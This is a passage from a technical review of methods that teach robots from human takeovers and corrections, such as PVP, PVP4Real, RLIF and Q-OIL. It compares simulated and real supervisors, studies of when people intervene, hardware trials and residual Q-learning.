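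Adding the simulator's reward didn't help, and Peng and colleagues suggest that this reward may not match what people want. A mismatch of scale could also explain the result. In MetaDrive, a good drive earns a total reward of about 350. With that reward in the TD loss, the value of a good action can rise far above 1, while the label loss keeps pulling it back to 1. The two losses then conflict even if the reward describes exactly what the person wants. The test therefore shows only that adding this reward without adjustment didn't improve PVP, not that rewards are useless for learning from interventions.

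The version with the reward had fewer crashes, 30 instead of 77 in training and 0.77 instead of 0.90 per test drive. It might be the better choice for someone who cares more about avoiding collisions than about arriving.

### The same methods in later tests

Several papers from the same research group have tested HACO and PVP in MetaDrive, with different supervisors and amounts of training. The first row is Li and colleagues' original result, and the next three come from the PVP paper. The two results at 10,000 steps come from Cai and colleagues' work on Predictive Preference Learning, and the last row comes from the tests of AIM.

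| Supervisor | Total steps | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, steering wheel (2022) | 30,000 | 83% | – |
| Person, steering wheel (2023) | 40,000 | 36% | 81% |
| Person, keyboard | 40,000 | 14% | 86% |
| Person, gamepad | 40,000 | 0% | 92% |
| Person | 10,000 | 11% | 46% |
| Trained network | 10,000 | 36% | 56% |
| Trained network | 2,000 | – | 62% |

With a person at a steering wheel, HACO had a success rate of 83% in one test and 36% in another, although the second test had more training. Li and colleagues had repeated their main experiment three times, with little variation. The difference may be partly due to how the person supervises. In Li and colleagues' own tests, HACO's success rate dropped to 40% when people intervened less often and for longer stretches. Results for these methods therefore depend partly on the supervisor, and comparisons within one paper are more reliable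 than comparisons across papers.

PVP beat HACO in every direct comparison, but its lead over simpler methods varies. When a trained network acted as the supervisor, PVP completed 62% of drives after 2,000 steps and HG-DAgger completed 61%, although PVP used less than half as much expert control. The network took over whenever its action differed enough from the robot's. With such a strict supervisor, copying the corrections may work nearly as well as learning values from them.

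### A trained driver in place of the human

Peng and colleagues tested PVP4Real in MetaDrive with a simulated supervisor, which let them repeat every experiment eight times. They trained the supervisor on the simulator's reward for 20 million steps. It completed about 80% of its drives and crashed in about 10%. It took over from the robot whenever its probability of choosing the robot's action was below 0.05.

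Over 40,000 steps, PVP4Real completed more of the task than HACO and used less expert control. Against PVP, Peng and colleagues claim only that PVP4Real needed less expert control. Since the main difference between PVP4Real and PVP is the cloning term, copying the human's actions seems to save the supervisor some work. TD3, which had the reward but no supervisor, learned hardly anything in the same number of steps.

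The simulated supervisor suits this method. Its takeovers depend on the robot's proposed action, so the action that triggered the takeover always gets the label $-1$. It also reacts immediately, and hands back control as soon as the robot's proposed action is acceptable, which makes cases like step 4 less common.

The takeover rule is also strict only where the expert's actions vary little. For continuous actions, the 0.05 threshold applies to a probability density, which is high near the expert's most likely action when its actions vary little and lower there when they vary more. Suppose the expert's steering and acceleration, each on a scale from $-1$ to 1, vary around their means with a standard deviation of 0.1. A proposal with the mean acceleration then triggers a takeover if its steering differs from the mean by more than about 0.34. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the limit is about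 0.80. A human who followed this rule would take over at once if the robot missed the only gap between two cars, but would hardly ever interfere on an empty road.

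## When and how people actually intervene

Many of the experiments described so far used simulated supervisors, because researchers can repeat them cheaply and set their skill and judgment exactly. Each one follows a rule for when to take over:

- A random supervisor takes over with the same probability at every step, whatever the robot does.
- A comparing supervisor takes over when the robot's action differs enough from its own. The trained driver that supervised PVP4Real worked roughly this way.
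- A value-based supervisor, like the one in RLIF's tests, takes over when the robot's action is worse than its own by more than a margin.
- A probit supervisor, as in MILE, becomes gradually more likely to take over as its own action looks better than the one it expects from the robot.

None of the four rules accounts for how the robot got into its current situation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their value-based rule may not fully represent how real people intervene, which is one reason they also tested RLIF with a human operator.

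Such rules can fail to trigger an intervention when a robot is stuck. Suppose the corridor robot stops behind a parked cart and edges left, then right, without passing it. The only reward is 1 for arriving, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A step in the wrong direction delays arrival by two steps, one to make the mistake and one to undo it, so it is worth $0.99^2 \approx 98\%$ of the best action. RLIF's simulated supervisor allows any action worth more than about 97% of the best one, apart from occasional random takeovers. Without those takeovers, it would leave the robot behind the cart forever, whereas a person would almost certainly step in.

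### Eight people supervising a learning robot arm

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared these assumptions with data from real people before designing Q-OIL, their learning method. Eight participants who already knew how to control robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, including picking up an object and putting it in a bin. They watched two camera views and steered the gripper with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 transitions, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them. Throughout training, the arm learned from both the interventions and a reward for success.

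To judge the actions, the team trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value functions, $Q^*$ and $V^*$. Only success is rewarded, so $V^*(s)$ is roughly $\gamma^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps the best policy would still need, and a high value means the state is close to success.

The robot's actions were about as good, relative to the best action available, when people took over as when they didn't. But progress over the preceding $k$ steps, measured as $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$, was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and every task. People seem to have intervened because the arm had stopped making progress.

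This finding undermines methods that attribute an intervention to the last action. After a long stall, the action that RLIF penalizes and the proposal that PVP4Real labels $-1$ may be no worse than the ones before them. RLIF can still pass some of the penalty back to earlier actions through TD learning. EIL labels a longer stretch as bad, which fits a stall better if the stretch is about as long as the stall.

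The study may exaggerate the effect, though. The paper describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot to be failing or making insufficient progress. If they had been told to do this, the finding partly reflects the instruction. The arm also couldn't hurt anyone, so participants could safely wait, whereas a supervisor who sees a robot heading for a pedestrian has no time to check whether its progress has plateaued.

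### Slow corrections and different solutions

Corrections were also worse than ordinary demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored an action $a$ by the ratio

$$\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of steps to success after taking $a$, and $a^*$ is the best action. A perfect action scores 1. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16.

An average of 3.16 is surprisingly high for single actions. One small wrong movement rarely triples the remaining time unless the arm drops something, so errors in the learned values probably inflate both averages. A second measure, which should be less sensitive to such errors, divides the number of steps saved over a whole takeover by the takeover's length. If a person controls the arm for 10 steps and brings it from 40 steps away from success to 34, the takeover scores 0.6. By this measure, 83.0% of takeovers fell short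 of the reference policy's pace, as expected, since that pace is close to the best possible. But 30.1% scored below zero, meaning the arm was further from success when the takeover ended than when it began.

HG-DAgger copies all of these actions, and so does PVP4Real's cloning term. PVP assumes that people always demonstrate the desired action, which Peng and colleagues list as a limitation. They report that poor human driving damages its learning.

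However, $Q^*$ measures only how quickly the task gets done. Someone who lifts an object high to keep it clear of a shelf loses several steps by this measure, even though they got exactly the movement they wanted. The scores can't distinguish such preferences from clumsiness. Preferences don't as easily explain why nearly a third of takeovers left the robot further from finishing the task, although some people may have been backing off to try another approach.

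Teegavarapu and colleagues compared people's actions with those of the robot's final policy at the states where people had intervened. The final policy's actions had values at least as high as the people's. Since the people and the policies both succeeded about 70–80% of the time, the team concludes that people and policies often pursued different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right.

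The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two findings, because a clumsy version of the same grasp would also score lower. If the conclusion is right, a policy that outputs one action per state could end up between the two grasps and miss the object. The policy could also fail to keep a person's preference for one side, because an arm trained with a task reward settles on whichever grasp works. PVP4Real has no task reward, so its policy may diverge less from the person's solution.

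### A simulated supervisor that responds to stalls

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their first finding into a new gate. With $\Delta$ for the robot's progress over the last $k$ steps, measured as before, the probability of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } \Delta < \delta,\\ \beta & \text{if } \Delta \ge \delta.\end{cases}$$

Here $\delta$ is the least progress the supervisor will tolerate. If the robot behind the cart is 100 steps from its destination, its value is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Ten good steps would raise that value by about 0.04, while ten steps of edging back and forth would leave it unchanged. With $k = 10$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the gate counts only the back-and-forth motion as a stall.

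The team set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from how often people intervened and chose one $k$ and one $\delta$ for all tasks and participants. They then tested the gate on held-out human data. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the gate predicted.

| Gate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
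| Robot's action worse than the best one | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress gate did best, but more than four out of five of the takeovers it predicted didn't happen. Some of these predictions may have missed a real takeover by only a few steps. The gate roughly describes when people intervene but can't reliably predict an individual takeover.

A simulated supervisor can be useful without good predictions if it shows which learning methods work best with people. Four participants trained simulated arms with six methods on two tasks, which took 48 runs. The team ranked the methods by final success rate and repeated the test with simulated supervisors. To compare two rankings, they used Spearman's correlation,

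$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods. With the progress gate, the ranking matched the human one exactly, so $\rho = 1.0$. The random gate and the gate based on single actions agreed less well.

An exact match in the order of six methods proves little here. A random ordering would match only once in 720 tries, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But three of the methods are closely related: Q-OIL, Q-OIL without cloning, and a method identical to Q-OIL with its bonus set to zero. If two methods perform about equally well, another four participants could easily reverse their order, and swapping two adjacent methods would lower $\rho$ to 0.94. Both tasks also seem to be among the three that supplied the data for tuning the gate. Nor does the result show that the simulated success rates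 were right, since $\rho$ depends only on the order.

The disagreement between the gates matters more for judging earlier experiments. HG-DAgger looked better with the gate based on single actions, while HIL, the reinforcement learning method from the study of eight people, did better with random takeovers. HG-DAgger could compete with the other methods when the simulated expert was flawless, but it fell behind as the expert got worse. The simulated supervisors for RLIF, MILE and PVP4Real all behaved much as the method under test assumes, so their results may reflect the choice of supervisor as much as the method.

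### What prompts a correction

Results from a physical robot arm were somewhat different. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analyzed data from 120 people who watched an arm put colored shapes into matching holes. Participants could grab and push the arm at any time, and did so in 3,585 of 7,435 trials. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that each success would raise their pay. In fact, the robot followed planned paths, some of which ended at the wrong hole or missed the holes.

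The team trained a network to predict from the robot's planned path whether and when the person would step in. It used seven features:

- whether the arm's direction matched a natural path to the goal
- how far the arm was from its expected next position on that path
- whether the arm was heading straight for the goal
- how steadily the arm kept its direction
- how clearly the movement revealed its destination
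- the distance to the goal
- how efficient the whole path was

Earlier models of corrections often rely on efficiency alone. The network given all seven features predicted corrections better than one given only efficiency, especially when the test included late corrections.

Removing any one feature never made predictions drastically worse. Efficiency helped predict later corrections. Heading straight for the goal mattered most when the test covered corrections in the first 80% or 90% of the path, and a steady direction mattered only when the test included the very last corrections. Removing the distance to the goal improved predictions in three of the four tests. Wang and colleagues infer that people attend less to how far the robot has to go than to whether it moves as they expect.

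This seems to conflict with the finding that people respond to stalled progress, since progress means a decrease in distance. But the robots behaved differently. Teegavarapu and colleagues' arm was still learning and could get stuck, while this one moved smoothly toward a sometimes wrong destination, so its supervisors had few stalls to react to. People may well respond to whatever signs of failure they see in a particular robot, in which case no single feature will explain takeovers for every robot.

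Both studies conclude that people respond to the robot's recent history as well as its current state. The comparison between seven features and one doesn't test this, because both networks had the whole path. Wang and Fitzgerald provide a better test in their reanalysis of 876 of these corrections. They assumed that the robot's behavior looks a little worse to the person at each step before the correction:

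$$V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}).$$

Here $x_t$ describes the robot's movement at step $t$. They trained a value function $V$ to satisfy these inequalities. A second network used the last 10 seconds of $V$'s values to estimate how soon the correction would come.

The network's estimates of when a correction would come were off by roughly 0.9 seconds on average, less than with an adaptation of MILE's gate. Giving the network the same values in shuffled order increased the error. The order may also reveal how far along its path the robot is, which could account for some of the benefit. Predictions were about as good for people whose data the network had never received. All 876 trials contained a correction, so the network only had to predict when it would come, not whether it would.

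### How much the timing reveals about the goal

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the moment of a correction helps a robot work out which goal the person has in mind. With $\xi$ for the robot's planned path and $t_c$ for the time of the correction, they used Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid t_c, \xi) \propto P(t_c \mid g, \xi).$$

For each possible goal $g$, the robot estimates how likely a correction at that moment would be if $g$ were the right goal. If a person stops an arm that is moving smoothly toward the red hole, the red hole becomes less likely to be the goal. The team combined this estimate with a prediction based on where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed it.

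Combining the push with its timing located the goal better than either alone for corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path. When the test included the latest corrections, adding the timing made the estimate worse than using the push alone. Once the person had let go of the arm, the timing added nothing, because people usually released it very close to the goal.

Only 876 corrections came in the first 90% of the path, which suggests that about three quarters came in the last tenth. Timing therefore helped in a minority of cases. Using it also required a model trained on trials with known goals, which PVP4Real doesn't have.

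People tend to wait until the end to intervene, which also weakens the case for treating a lack of intervention as approval. An arm heading for the wrong hole usually went uncorrected for most of its path, so EIL would label much of that movement as good enough.

### Less patience with better robots

In Wang and colleagues' earlier study of 60 people, participants missed more necessary corrections with a weak robot than with a better one, and they also corrected the weak robot later in its movement. When the arm took direct paths, people corrected the better robot with 14% of its path left, on average, and the weaker one with only 5% left. When the arm exaggerated its movements to make its destination obvious, the figures were 16% and 4%.

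People also made unnecessary corrections to the better robot more often. They corrected 9.8% of the trials in which it would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the weaker robot. Together with the rates of missed corrections, these averages imply that about 23% of corrections to the better robot were unnecessary, compared with fewer than 1% for the weaker robot. The 23% is a rough figure because the rate of unnecessary corrections varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

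This means that a takeover late in training may be weaker evidence of a mistake than one early on, but RLIF and PVP4Real give both the same label. The simulated gates also use the same standard however much the robot improves.

The corrections also varied in quality. People who pushed the arm harder and longer tended to place the shape more precisely, although the correlation was weak. An imprecise correction may therefore reflect how much effort the person was willing to make, as well as their skill.

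### Why people wait

Psychologists have studied a similar decision in parents. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models a parent who watches a child attempt something difficult, such as fastening a strap. Each second, the child succeeds with a probability that the parent doesn't know. The parent estimates it as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start at values that describe the parent's initial belief and each failure adds 1 to $\beta$. Each further attempt carries a penalty $r_c$ for time and frustration. The reward is $r_{\text{success}}$ if the child succeeds alone and a smaller amount, $r_{\text{takeover}}$, if the parent finishes the job.

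Since every failure lowers the parent's estimate, the best strategy in this model comes down to a simple rule. The parent should take over once

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} < \frac{r_c}{r_{\text{success}} - r_{\text{takeover}}}.$$

Suppose success is worth 1, a takeover is worth 0, and each attempt subtracts 0.1. A parent who starts with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, which gives the child an even chance of success, takes over after nine failures. A parent who doubts the child more, with $\beta = 4$, takes over after six. If the first parent valued the child's own success twice as much, they would take over after 19 failures.

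Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with 60 parents whose four- and five-year-olds were putting on hockey gear. Parents took over more when they considered their child less capable and when the step was harder. They took over less after reading a note saying that dressing teaches children useful skills. Difficulty made a clear difference only for parents who doubted their child's ability. Parents rated that ability afterward, so some may have given lower ratings because they had just done half the dressing themselves. *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting* (2024) adds a survey in which 77 parents reported taking over less on tasks they thought taught their child more.

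The model describes parents and children, but it shows why a sensible supervisor might watch a robot fail several times without acting. They still expect the robot to manage, even though they don't approve of the failures. A supervisor who believes that the robot learns from its own attempts has another reason to wait. MILE's effort cost $c$ could account for some of this reluctance, but it stays the same after every failure, whereas the parent eventually stops waiting.

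The model also predicts that people will wait longer when they think highly of the learner, but people supervising the better robot arm intervened sooner. The stakes may explain this. A child who fumbles with a strap loses a few seconds, while a block in the wrong hole ended the trial and, participants believed, cost them money. In Chen and colleagues' table-clearing experiments, however, people intervened less once they trusted the robot, so a learner can't safely assume that people's confidence in it will make them either more or less ready to intervene.

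### Fatigue and delay

There is little evidence on fatigue. Peng and colleagues assume that supervisors stay attentive throughout training, though their participants did find jerky robots tiring. But in the study of 60 people, who each supervised 64 trials in about an hour, missed corrections were more common in the first half than in the second, probably because participants were still learning what to expect from the robot. It is also easier to stay attentive for an hour of varied trials with a promised bonus than for a day beside a delivery robot that rarely makes mistakes.

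Delay is just as hard to determine, because people can also take over late to give the robot another chance. The person who wants 0.7 m of clearance but takes over at 0.40 m may have been waiting to see whether the robot would turn by itself. If it had turned at 0.45 m, they might have been content.

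## Results on physical robots

Researchers can reset a simulator to an earlier moment and try the action that the supervisor overrode, but they cannot restore a real corridor, with its pedestrians and lighting, to exactly the same state.

Mistakes also do more harm on physical robots. In the simulated PVP sessions with a keyboard, the car crashed about once every 520 steps. At that rate, a 2,000-step session in the corridor would include about four collisions, possibly with people.

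Peng and colleagues list noisy sensors and delays in remote control among the reasons few groups had tried these methods on real robots. If a joystick command takes 0.2 s to arrive, the drifting robot is 6 cm closer to the wall when the correction starts. The log may also pair the person's action with a different image from the one they reacted to.

PVP4Real trains while the robot drives, so a laptop has to finish each round of acting and updating within 0.2 s. Shrinking the camera images from 1,280 by 720 pixels to 84 by 84 helps by cutting the number of pixels to process by a factor of about 130. Even so, hardware and training overhead stretched the seven minutes of driving to as long as 15 minutes. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the policy fixed while they collect corrections and training it afterward. But the supervisor may then have to correct the same mistake many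 times before the robot learns anything.

A person must also be able to steer the robot through the task. Peng and colleagues' joystick sends only a forward speed and a turning speed, which the robot's built-in controllers convert into motor commands. This lets a person drive a four-legged robot without controlling each leg.

Taking over a humanoid robot is much harder. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator controls one through motion capture. The operator's pose may not match the robot's at the moment of takeover, so the controller has to smooth the transition. The researchers also cut the pause between robot and human control from the recording.

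Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, built a device for taking over a two-armed robot on wheels. The operator holds two small motorized arms that follow the policy's commands while the robot works alone, so the arms are already roughly in position when the operator takes over. Touching a grip gives the operator control of the robot's arms, torso, base and grippers all at once. The parts for one arm assembly and its accessories cost about $1,257.

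### Seven minutes in a corridor

Peng and colleagues trained the navigation policy from scratch on the Coco Robotics delivery robot. During training, they varied the positions of the obstacles and the routes of the people in the corridor. Some people walked straight across the robot's path, so it also had to learn to stop suddenly.

They then tested the policy without a supervisor in 20 trials of each sub-task. For comparison, they trained a behavior cloning policy on about 2,000 steps of human driving.

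| Sub-task | What counts as success | PVP4Real | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving straight | Reaching the other end of an empty corridor | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Static obstacles | Passing one obstacle without a collision | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Moving people | Getting past one walking person without a collision | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Emergency stop | Stopping when a person suddenly appears, then moving on after they leave | 1.00 | 0.60 |

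The cloned robot did worse in an empty corridor than among obstacles, but a trial in the empty corridor covered all 20 m, while the obstacles stood 5 m apart and each one counted separately. If a 20 m corridor contains three obstacles and a robot has a 0.85 chance of passing each, it gets past all three with probability $0.85^3$, or about 61%. The same calculation gives the cloned robot about 13%.

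The cloned robot also made emergency stops where it should have kept going. Peng and colleagues suspect that it had learned to respond to irrelevant details of the images, which can change with the lighting.

### Following a person

In the second task, the robot followed a person around an empty parking lot at a distance of about 4 m. Existing detection and tracking software located the person in the camera image and drew a box around them. For each of the last five frames, the policy received the box's position and size and a number indicating whether the box was valid, a total of 25 numbers covering one second.

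Peng and colleagues trained policies for the delivery robot and the four-legged Unitree Go2. A trial failed if the robot lost track of the person, came closer than 1 m or fell more than 5 m behind.

| Person's movement | Delivery robot: PVP4Real | Delivery robot: cloning | Go2: PVP4Real | Go2: cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Left curve | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
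| Right curve | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sharp turn | – | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sudden stop | 0.85 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In the sharp-turn test, the person immediately walked off at a right angle to the robot's heading, which nobody had done during training. PVP4Real succeeded in every trial, while cloning failed in all of them.

The likely reason is that a competent human driver rarely loses sight of the person, so the cloning data seldom included examples of what to do when the box disappears. A half-trained robot loses the person more often, and the supervisor then shows it how to recover. When the person left the picture during the test, the PVP4Real policy could use earlier frames to infer which way they had gone. The cloned robot turned the wrong way in Peng and colleagues' illustrated example.

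On their project page, Peng and colleagues give training times of 20 minutes for navigation and 10 for following, but in the paper they report that training took no more than 15 minutes. They also name the Go2 as the navigation robot on the page, whereas in the paper they describe mounting the navigation camera on the delivery robot. Videos on the page show the policies working in places where they were not trained, but no success rates accompany the videos.

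### How much 20 trials can show

The robot passed 17 of 20 static obstacles, but its true success rate could be well above or below 85%. A true rate $p$ is compatible with the result, by the usual 95% standard, if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it:

$$|0.85 - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{20}}.$$

Solving for $p$ gives a range from about 0.64 to 0.95, so the robot might fail at one obstacle in three or at only one in twenty. Even a score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of 84%.

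Most of the differences between PVP4Real and cloning are too large to be luck, most clearly the 20 successes against 5 in the empty corridor and 20 against 0 on the sharp turn. With static obstacles, PVP4Real succeeded 17 times and cloning 10, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 4% of the time. On left curves, the delivery robot succeeded 16 times with PVP4Real and 12 times with cloning, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

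These calculations treat the trials as independent, but the robot may have met several of the obstacles on the same trip down the corridor. They also cover only the variation between trials of one policy. Training again could produce a better or worse policy, especially with a different supervisor. Peng and colleagues repeated their simulations eight times but don't report how much the results varied between training runs for the real robots.

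### Corrections or proxy values

PVP4Real differs from cloning in two ways. It learns from situations the robot got into by itself, and it uses that data to fit proxy values. Cloning was the only hardware baseline, so the trials can't show how much each difference contributed.

The cloned policy did worse than PVP4Real even though it had more human driving to learn from. It had about 2,000 steps of human driving, whereas PVP4Real had 2,000 steps in total and the person controlled only some of them. But cloning may be capable of better results than these, because its training went through those 2,000 steps 5,000 times, which could have encouraged the policy to memorize details of the images.

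Ai and colleagues provide evidence that corrections alone can make a large difference. They tested six tasks on real robots, including hanging up a mug, making microwave popcorn and packing books into a basket. They used cloning to improve each starting policy with either 100 more full demonstrations or 100 supervised episodes collected in four rounds. From the supervised episodes, the policy copied only what the person did during takeovers.

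In 25 trials per task, average success was 63% with the extra demonstrations and 95% with the corrections. The corrections' advantage ranged from 20 to 44 percentage points. PVP4Real's average advantage over cloning was 49 points in the corridor, 25 points when the delivery robot followed a person and 36 points when the Go2 did. The tasks are too different for us to subtract one set of gaps from the other. Still, cloning on corrections produced gains of a similar size without proxy values, so the PVP4Real trials could have turned out much the same with HG-DAgger.

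Corrections also helped in Jiang and colleagues' task of putting a lemon in a drawer. X-VLA succeeded in 0% of trials after training on either 10 or 30 demonstrations. Adding five episodes of corrections to the 10 demonstrations, again with cloning, raised its success rate to 68%.

Jiang and colleagues also trained policies on the same corrections with and without the overridden actions, a control that the PVP4Real trials lack. Using the overridden actions helped only when supervisors had a preview of the robot's motion, which PVP4Real's supervisors did not have.

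However, Jiang and colleagues' method doesn't use TD learning, which was the most important part of PVP in simulation. TD learning may well help on real robots too, but Peng and colleagues tested its effect only in simulation.

Training for such a test would take only about five hours, with four methods and five 15-minute runs per method. Testing would take more work. If each of the 20 policies had the same 80 navigation trials as before, someone would have to set up 1,600 trials, many with a person walking in front of the robot.

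### Other robots trained without a task reward

Expert Intervention Learning and RLIF trained real robots without a task reward before PVP4Real did, but each started with at least one demonstration. PVP4Real learned from raw images with no demonstrations or earlier training. The other recent methods below all start from a policy that already has some ability or training.

In *MEReQ*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) used a robot arm that could already push a wine bottle to a target but sometimes pushed too high and knocked it over. A supervisor took over whenever the arm didn't aim for the bottom of the bottle. The starting policy had its own reward for reaching the target, but the algorithm had to infer the preference for pushing low from the takeovers.

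| Method | Robot and task | Starting policy | Human effort | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP4Real | Wheeled and four-legged robots: corridor, following a person | None | About 7 minutes of supervision per training session | Cloning on about 2,000 steps of driving | 80–100% success per sub-task, against 0–100% |
| MILE | Arm: block through a matching hole | Unable to do the task | 12 supervised attempts | Imitation methods with the same number of attempts | 80% success, against little improvement |
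| I3L | Arm and two-armed mobile robot: six household and assembly tasks | Trained on demonstrations | 100 supervised episodes per task | 100 more demonstrations | 92–100% success, against 48–80% |
| PHIL | Arm: banana, towel, carrot, lemon | Trained on 3 or 10 demonstrations | 5 supervised episodes per task, with a preview | Cloning on the same corrections | 54% average success, against 40% |
| MEReQ | Arm: pushing a bottle near its base | Trained in simulation with a reward | 423 human-controlled steps | Inferring the whole reward | Same intervention rate with fewer human-controlled steps |

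The table can't show which method is best, because the tasks and starting policies differ so much. PVP4Real has the shortest training time, but driving with two speed commands is also the simplest kind of control in the table. PVP4Real's two tasks are short and reactive. The robot needs no map or destination, and one second of history is usually enough to choose the next action. Peng and colleagues name longer navigation tasks with a goal and object-handling tasks as the next step.

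The measures of human effort also differ. Ai and colleagues found that the time the operator spent in control fell by 72% between the first and fourth rounds, averaged over six real and two simulated tasks. But the operator has to watch every episode in full, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure total operator time. A typical episode lasts about 24 seconds for fitting a peg and 83 seconds for the household tasks, so watching 100 episodes takes about 40 minutes for the peg and 2.3 hours for a household task, not counting the time to reset the scene.

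People also differed in how much of the time they controlled the same robot. Three operators each trained a robot arm to hang up a mug. In the first round, one was in control 35% of the time and the other two about 16%. Over all three rounds, their shares fell to 20%, 15% and 12%. We can't tell from these figures whether the first operator had higher standards or simply took longer over each correction.

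MILE's test is less favorable to the other methods than it looks, because Korkmaz and Bıyık gave none of the methods any demonstrations, and the imitation methods normally start with some. In one of their simulated tasks, the imitation methods became competitive with MILE once they had expert demonstrations. The real-robot result therefore shows that MILE has an advantage when only corrections are available, which is the situation PVP4Real is meant for, but MILE may not have that advantage in general.

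### Whether the robots learned what people wanted

The success rates are a weak measure of whether the robots did the tasks the way their supervisors wanted. In the parking lot, the robot was meant to stay about 4 m from the person, but a trial counted as a failure only if the distance fell below 1 m or rose above 5 m. A robot that followed at 1.2 m would have scored 100%. In the corridor, a robot could succeed by passing every obstacle with 5 cm to spare, even if its supervisor wanted 0.7 m.

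Korkmaz and Bıyık came closer to measuring preferences by having their 10 participants watch the robot before and after training and rate its performance. Most considered the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation adequate. But someone could give such a rating because the block went into the hole, without having any view on how the arm moved.

Chen and colleagues counted the steps a human supervisor controlled before the supervisor's share of control fell below 5%. Their method took 423 such steps on average over three training runs. Two methods that inferred the whole reward, instead of only the part missing from the starting policy, took 564 and 879. This measure is closer to PVP4Real's aim than a success rate is, because the robot could push the bottle to the target every time and still fail the test by pushing too high.

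But a low intervention rate can also mean that the supervisor is reluctant to take over. In simulation, Chen and colleagues also compared the learned policy's behavior with the expert's, including how high each held the tool above the table, but they didn't report this comparison for the real arm. Peng and colleagues could have made a similar comparison in the parking lot by recording how far behind the person the robot stayed.

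## Adding a prior policy or a task reward

A robot that learns only to avoid takeovers may never move, so researchers often give it more information about the task. One option is a prior policy, which the robot has before anyone supervises it. This keeps the setting reward-free as long as the prior wasn't trained with a reward. The other option is a task reward, usually 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

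### Adjusting a policy whose reward is unknown

Suppose a robot already drives fairly well but passes closer to walls than its new supervisor would like. Training on takeovers should change that habit without changing the rest of its driving. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this policy customization, which means adapting a policy to requirements that nobody considered during training while preserving its existing properties.

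Li, Tang and colleagues introduced a way to do this in *Residual Q-Learning* (2023). Their method treats the prior policy $\pi_0$ as the best policy for some unknown reward $r_0$, and assumes that the probability of each action rises exponentially with its Q-value. A designer adds a *residual reward* $r_R$ for the new requirement, and the algorithm looks for the best policy for $r_0 + r_R$. It learns only $Q_R$, the difference between the new and the old Q-values, which satisfies

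$$Q_R(s,a) = r_R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \pi_0(a' \mid s')\, e^{Q_R(s',a')/\alpha}\Big].$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how random the policies are. The old reward $r_0$ is missing because the equations for the old and new Q-values both contain it, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. All the algorithm needs to know about the old task is how likely the prior is to choose each action. The new policy multiplies those probabilities by a correction:

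$$\pi_n(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{Q_R(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Take the endless, uniform corridor with a single state, and suppose the residual reward is $-1$ for steering into the wall and 0 for anything else. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the correction divides the probability of steering into the wall by $e^5 \approx 148$ relative to the other two actions:

| Action | Prior policy | After residual Q-learning |
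|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 60% | 85.5% |
| Stand still | 10% | 14.2% |
| Steer into the wall | 30% | 0.3% |

Driving on is still six times as likely as standing still, as it was under the prior. RLIF has no prior, so it would end up choosing each about half the time.

### RIFT: avoiding takeovers while staying close to the prior

In Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), Pronovost and colleagues derive the residual reward from takeovers. The robot acts until the run ends or the supervisor stops it. The step that triggers the intervention gets a reward of $-1$ and every other step gets 0, and residual Q-learning then updates the policy. If the person controls the robot after stopping it, RIFT can add those steps to the data with a reward of 0. The person's actions don't have to be good, because RIFT doesn't copy them.

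With $\phi(s,a)$ for the probability of an intervention, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_n(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior's, and $\omega$ is the weight on that distance. If some policy avoids all interventions, then as $\omega$ shrinks toward 0, RIFT chooses among all such policies as if $\log \pi_0(a \mid s)$ were the reward for each step, while RLIF chooses among them with a reward of 0.

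The prior can therefore supply a preference that the supervisor doesn't enforce. The reluctant supervisor wants 0.7 m of clearance but doesn't insist on it, so takeovers alone can't teach the robot to keep that distance. If the prior is a clone of that supervisor's driving, it probably keeps about 0.7 m already, and RIFT should leave that clearance unchanged.

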